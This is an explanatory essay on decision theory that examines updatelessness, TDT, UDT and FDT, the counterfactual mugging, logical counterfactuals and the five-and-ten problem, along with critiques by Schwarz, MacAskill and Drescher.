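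In Nesov's game, an open-minded agent pays. She hears of the game only after the toss, but she can ask what probabilities she should have assigned beforehand, and for a coin that Omega calls fair, that is one half for each side. This gives her a reason to pay even though she never had a plan. But she needs a way to set priors for possibilities she has just learned of, and the paper doesn't settle how to do that or how to handle mathematical discoveries. When someone mentions No-mega to her, she has to decide what probability it should have had, and her answer to Omega may change. LessWrong's entry on *Open-minded updatelessness*, which Demski last edited in May 2026, still describes the approach as an aim: to allow some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. It also lists another of his proposals, *Geometric UDT*, from November 2025.

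Other researchers doubt that anyone will find a clear cutoff. One who had worked on updatelessness with Demski concluded in 2024 that the conflict between learning and commitment is a basic feature of agents who learn about one another, and that which facts to update on is a free choice that no theory has yet settled. An agent with our present knowledge would find a few commitments clearly good, a few clearly bad, and most hard to judge without further thought, which she may have reason to avoid. The same researcher compared strict updatelessness to staking everything on a bet with good odds. People who bet that way may have higher expected winnings than those who hold something back, but they tend not to last as long. Agents who always update are vulnerable too, because others can exploit them until they have little left.

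Dai became less confident in UDT. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he wrote that he was really not sure whether it was even on the right track. He thought FDT's supporters might have interested more philosophers if they had presented this line of work as a source of new puzzles instead of a clear advance. His list of unsolved problems includes commitment races and the lack of a workable way to be updateless about mathematics.

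He also lists a case in which causal agents earn more. Most of a population follow TDT or UDT, a few follow CDT, and nobody can tell which are which. Random pairs play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation pays $2 each, mutual betrayal pays $1 each, and a lone betrayer gets $3 while the victim gets nothing. If nine in ten are TDT agents, they cooperate, because their partner is probably running the same computation, and they average $1.80. The causal agents betray everyone and average $2.80. They therefore have no reason to wish for a different decision theory, although the argument from CDT to TDT assumed they would. One reply is that an agent always benefits when others wrongly think it is like them, and that this is no more a fault in TDT than successful cheating is a fault in honesty.

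The problem on Dai's list most relevant to the mugging is that of indexical values, which are preferences about what happens to oneself, here and now, rather than about the world as a whole. Someone who wants only the money that she herself will end up with has such values. Dai says that they are not reflectively consistent, and that UDT deals with them by assuming that the agent doesn't have them. But people do seem to have them. So even if we knew which earlier viewpoint to adopt, a person who cares about her own branch could ask why she should adopt it, and Dai offers no answer. He also lists the problem of defining what would follow if a computation had a different output. TDT and UDT both need such a definition to evaluate any choice.

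## Is there a fact about what would follow if a fixed program answered differently?

If a TDT agent is a fixed program that will refuse Omega, then the statement that its computation returns "pay" is false in the same way as "7 is even". To evaluate paying, the agent still has to suppose that the statement is true and work out what else would be different. Philosophers call such suppositions counterpossibles, and Yudkowsky's successors usually call them logical counterfactuals.

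Some claims about what would follow from something impossible seem sensible. Mathematicians write P = NP for the hypothesis that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. If it were true, much of the internet's encryption would fail. Soares and Fallenstein observe in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that this inference would seem just as sound after someone had proved the hypothesis false. But in standard logic a contradiction implies every statement, a rule known as the principle of explosion, so the false hypothesis would also imply that the encryption is safe.

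To see what this means for the mugging, let k be the amount by which supposing "pay" instead of "refuse" raises the probability that Omega predicted payment. While heads and tails are equally likely, paying beats refusing by

½ × 10,000k − ½ × 100 = 5,000k − 50

A causal agent who regards the prediction as settled sets k at zero and gets the −$50 found earlier. A TDT agent facing a perfect Omega sets k at one and gets $4,950. Any value of k above 1 per cent favours paying.

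After tails, paying costs a TDT agent $100 whatever k is, so her refusal hardly depends on whether there is a fact about k. Her earlier wish to be a payer does depend on it, at least once Omega has made its prediction and she can no longer causally influence it. UDT's and FDT's reasons for paying depend on it too. If there is no such fact, the $4,950 expected gain from being a payer seems to result from a convention.

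### Imagining what one does not yet know to be impossible

Yudkowsky accepts that a TDT agent imagines impossible worlds, and replies that every chooser does. Whatever rule an agent follows, her computation will return only one of the options she considers. He thinks it matters only whether she can tell, while deliberating, that the other options are impossible.

He compares a TDT agent who is still deliberating to mathematicians before Fermat's Last Theorem was proved. They could reason coherently about what would follow if the theorem were false, but once they had a proof, that supposition led straight to a contradiction. The agent may have a good idea of what she will do, but she doesn't know it as a logical fact while more thought could still change her answer.

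He thinks causal agents are worse off. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs an exact simulation of the agent. When a causal agent imagines taking only box B and finding it empty, she imagines one computation giving two different results, and even before she decides, she can see that this is impossible.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejects a similar charge in *On Functional Decision Theory*, which grew out of his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. He says that a causal theorist who considers taking one box imagines that her decision function recommends one box, and that nothing impossible happens in that scenario. This reply works well for a fallible predictor, who may have got this agent wrong. It works less well for an exact simulation, because the box could then be empty only if the same function had recommended two boxes a moment earlier.

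Yudkowsky's defence is also limited, because it depends on the agent's ignorance of what she will choose. A TDT agent who understands the theory can derive in a few lines that she will refuse to pay after tails. If she treats this as proved, she knows that paying is impossible, and the defence no longer gives her a way to evaluate it. She can always claim that she hasn't finished deliberating, but a theory of choice shouldn't have to rely on that.

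### Trying the other act

Evidence can't easily settle the dispute. Each theory can correctly predict the result of the act its follower performs, and their predictions differ about acts that nobody performs. Yudkowsky therefore calls EDT, CDT and TDT all unfalsifiable. But he claims an advantage for TDT, because its followers can test their predictions by trying the other act once, out of curiosity.

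In Newcomb's problem, a TDT agent predicts that box B would be empty if she took both boxes, and if she tries it, the box is empty. A causal agent who expects to take both boxes predicts that box B would be empty even if she took it alone, but if she tries that, she finds a million dollars. The causal agent can revise her prediction just for that test, but Yudkowsky thinks this is cheating, as it would be if a physicist borrowed a rival's prediction whenever someone proposed an unusual experiment.

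He also gives the causal theorist's answer, which is that the proper experiment is for some outside force, unknown to the predictor, to press the button for box B alone. The box would then be empty, as CDT predicts. This experiment changes the act but not the decision, whereas Yudkowsky's changes both.

An example in *Embedded Agency* shows how much this can matter. Some learning agents occasionally act at random to discover the consequences. Suppose such an agent wants a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A random theft might not hurt its chances, because the interviewer couldn't have predicted it or might excuse it as an anomaly. But if the agent concluded that stealing was worthwhile and made a habit of it, the interviewer would see this in the code and not hire it. The random theft therefore doesn't show the agent the consequences of *deciding* to steal,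 which supports Yudkowsky's version of the test.

The test is much less informative in the mugging. If a TDT agent tries paying after tails, she loses $100, as every theory predicts. The disputed claim is that a payer would have received $10,000 on heads, and she can't observe that when the coin has landed tails. She could play many rounds with new coins, always paying on tails, and see whether Omega rewards her on heads. That would be good evidence that Omega tracks her policy, but it would be evidence about other tosses, and she would need a further principle to apply it to the original toss.

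### Putting logic into the graph

Soares and Fallenstein looked for a procedure that would turn a description of the world into answers about logical counterfactuals. They first tried performing surgery on a node for the agent's algorithm, as TDT does.

Their example is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one program, with Dai's payoffs of 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects. Arrows run from the shared node to both acts, so the procedure compares 2 with 1 and recommends cooperation. It is hard to say where such a graph comes from. A detailed description of the world is in terms of transistors or molecules, and somebody has to recognise that two collections of them run the same algorithm. The other copy might be written in a different programming language, or its code might be deliberately obscure.

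Recognising exact copies isn't enough either. Suppose the opponent does what you do 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise. With arrows to the opponent's act from your algorithm and from a source of randomness, the values are:

cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6

defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

Without the arrow from your algorithm, defecting is better by one unit, so the recommendation depends on an arrow that nobody knows how to derive from a physical description.

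There is also no general rule for determining how a change in one algorithm's output would affect other algorithms. Pearl's surgery works because the graph already specifies how each variable responds to the ones that influence it. It is much less clear how a different output from one algorithm would affect a second algorithm that never refers to the first but tends to agree with it, or one that relies on a rough model of the first.

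Yudkowsky ran into this problem when he considered predictors who are good but not perfect. He dealt with it by drawing an arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction, reasoning that changing the agent's algorithm would change the prediction but changing the prediction wouldn't affect the agent. He called this "somewhat ad-hoc" and thought causal graphs might be the wrong tool for uncertainty about mathematics. In the mugging, the arrow makes k greater than zero.

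### The five-and-ten problem

Soares and Fallenstein's second attempt, the proof search that led to paying Omega, needs no graph because a valid proof accounts for every copy of the agent, however obscure its code. Its problem is the word "if" in the statements it tries to prove, such as "if the agent returns 'pay', the average winnings are $4,950". In formal logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false.

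Suppose a machine always returns Low, although High would be worth 3, Medium 2 and Low 1. To find the machine's best option, the procedure starts with the best outcome, 3, and looks for a proof that some option leads to it. It happens to consider Medium first. Because the machine provably doesn't return Medium, "if it returns Medium, the outcome is 3" is provable, and the procedure recommends Medium. Soares and Fallenstein wonder what it means to ask what would happen if this machine chose High, and they ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent.

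*Embedded Agency* describes an agent that reasons about itself, wants only money, and can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It spends some time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. The agent receives whichever bill it chooses.

This agent takes the five if it has enough time to search. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the five it gets $5, and if it takes the ten it gets $0".

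1. Suppose P has a proof that the agent can find. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the five.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true. It doesn't take the ten, so the second half is true as well, because its "if" clause is false.
3. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent can prove this from its own source code.
4. By a theorem that Löb published in 1955, whenever one can prove that a proof of P would make P true, one can prove P.
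5. So P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the five.

The agent hasn't made a logical error, and everything it has proved is true. It also can't learn from experience that the ten is worth more, because it never takes the ten.

Obvious repairs don't work reliably. The agent could examine short proofs first and take whichever bill does better in the first proof it finds. It then takes the ten in this simple environment, but in a more complicated one the misleading proof may be shorter. Giving the agent some uncertainty about what it will do can also fail. Suppose it nearly always takes the left-hand path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It may then associate going right with being broken, and so keep going left however good the right-hand path is.

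Soares and Fallenstein, citing work by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, explain that the procedure that starts with the best outcome avoids misleading proofs when it evaluates itself. In the five-and-ten problem, a misleading proof links taking the ten to a bad outcome, and the agent makes the proof's conclusion true by avoiding the ten. In the procedure that starts with the best outcome, a misleading proof would link an act to the best outcome by proving that the agent never performs the act. The agent would then perform it, contradicting the proof. No such proof exists if arithmetic is consistent, so an agent of this kind that pays Omega is not misled by a false conditional.

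The guarantee covers only the best outcome the agent can *prove*, and it gives no general method for environments that involve chance. Writing the mugging as a program that returns average winnings avoids the problem with chance, but the average gives heads its prior weight, which the refuser rejects.

An agent can do badly even when its proofs are sound. In a game devised by Slepnev, a human and an agent that can fully simulate him each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers sum to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human trusts the agent to predict his choice, so he writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1. It gets only $1 because the human could rely on its ability to predict him.

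### When are two computations the same?

Omega doesn't have to run a copy of your mind to predict you. As a schoolboy, Gauss was told to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and he saw that the answer was 5,050 without doing the additions. Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that a quick calculation can faithfully predict a slow one. If each of two outputs lets you deduce the other, he treats them as a single logical node. A predictor can also ignore irrelevant differences. If it simulates you in a blue room, it can expect you to decide the same way in a green one, unless you have a reason to care about the colour.

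William MacAskill's 2019 critique of FDT challenges the idea that there is a fact about which algorithm a physical object runs. He imagines a foreign calculator like ours except that its signs are inverted, so it displays −5 for 2 + 3. It may be adding the numbers and then negating the sum, or its users may write positive numbers with a minus sign, in which case it is doing ordinary addition. The machinery is the same either way, and only the users' conventions differ. MacAskill thinks that what a person ought to do shouldn't depend on such a matter of interpretation.

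Yudkowsky's rule for merging nodes gives a defender a partial answer. She can deduce each calculator's display from the other's, so she can link them without deciding what the minus sign means. If Omega's model of you prints "refuse" exactly when you would pay, and Omega knows the output is reversed, Omega still gives the $10,000 to payers. The test is then whether you can infer one result from the other, rather than whether the two computations are the same.

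Gary Drescher had shown in a 2010 post on TDT that inference isn't a safe guide to what depends on a decision. In his version of the transparent boxes, the predictor considers two statements: that you will take only the large box if you see it full, and that a certain remote digit of π is zero. It fills the large box if exactly one of them is true. You see that the box is full. If you take one box, you can infer that the digit isn't zero, and if you take both, you can infer that it is. If inference were the test, the digit would depend on your decision, and with a large enough bet on zero you would take both boxes to win it. That is absurd, because nothing you do affects π. Drescher concluded that TDT needs an account of what a choice would bring about, beyond what it lets us infer, and that providing one was the problem TDT had been supposed to avoid.

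Soares and Fallenstein use a problem with a similar structure to criticize evidential agents. An honest researcher knows whether a company is about to suffer a scandal that would cost a trading program $150 million. He asks the program for $100 million only if either there is a scandal or the program will pay, but not both. An evidential program pays because paying is a sign that there is no scandal, and so it wastes $100 million. If the scandal were instead a mathematical fact, a TDT agent that relied on inference would make the same mistake.

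Yudkowsky's reason for his ad hoc arrow suggests a way to avoid this problem. If you rewrote the agent's program, a competent prediction would change, but the digit of π would not. The same test explains why a graph of the mugging should have an arrow from D to the prediction and none from D to the coin. This test concerns what a *different* program would do, which is an ordinary possibility. If it is the right test, it becomes less clear why anyone needs to suppose that this very program returns something it doesn't.

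### Schwarz's alternative

Schwarz asks why Yudkowsky and Soares want an agent to suppose a mathematical falsehood. The agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a given act in the problem she faces. Such agents exist, so the supposition is possible. In the mugging, this supposition gives the same figures before the toss, because an accurate Omega correctly predicts whether each kind of agent pays.

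This would remove most of the mystery from k, but it would raise a question that TDT's surgery was meant to answer. People of a certain kind have other things in common. In the gum problem, the kind of person who chews is more likely to carry the dangerous gene, so a theory that recommends chewing has to explain why we can suppose that someone is a chewer without also supposing that she is more likely to carry the gene.

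Schwarz has several objections to the impossible version. When mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime, they accept whatever follows, including a contradiction, and conclude that the supposition was false. If FDT's suppositions worked like that, a recommendation to take two boxes would imply that box B was empty, that it was full, and that it contained a round square. The agent's probabilities would also stop making sense, because she would remain certain of the axioms of arithmetic while supposing something they rule out.

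He also asks whether an agent who imagines FDT recommending a different act in one problem may hold fixed its recommendation in another. If she can't, she could end up choosing an act for its benefits in an unrelated problem. The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma raised a smaller version of this question, since a TDT agent's winnings there depend on whether her two answers share a node, and TDT doesn't specify whether they do.

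In Schwarz's own example, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that they would make him miserable, but he would rather live miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably not exist, so FDT recommends that he have children and be miserable.

A commenter replied that the story can't be consistent if every generation reasons this way without error. Each father must have had a father who made the same choice, and the first in the line had no such reason to have children. The commenter argued more generally that, with perfect predictors, nearly all the cases where FDT does worse than CDT are logically impossible. Schwarz answered that he had meant the predictors and fathers to be reliable but fallible, which makes the bad outcomes possible.

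The commenter's argument doesn't support paying Omega, even if Omega predicts perfectly, because an agent who pays and an agent who refuses can both hear "tails" without contradiction.

### Choosing a rule for its results

Yudkowsky's logical nodes describe an agent's uncertainty, which behaves in some ways like uncertainty about causes. He doesn't claim that computations exist in a separate realm and physically affect calculators. Since nobody can observe a counterfactual, he recommends choosing whichever rule for imagining counterfactuals brings good results when one acts on it. On this view, the success of agents who set k near one is enough to justify that setting.

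*Embedded Agency* considers the possibility that there are no correct counterfactuals. They may seem obvious to us only because we invent the decision problem from outside and leave a gap in it for the agent. But it still treats the question as open, because people choosing between $5 and $10 do take the $10, and no formal theory yet captures what they are doing when they reject the $5. Soares and Fallenstein are unsure whether a satisfactory account exists.

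Yudkowsky's practical standard of choosing a rule by its results may be enough for Newcomb's problem, since the agents who link their choice to the prediction visibly leave with a million dollars. Applying it to the mugging requires first settling the original disagreement over whether to judge agents by their average over both sides of the coin or by how they do on tails.
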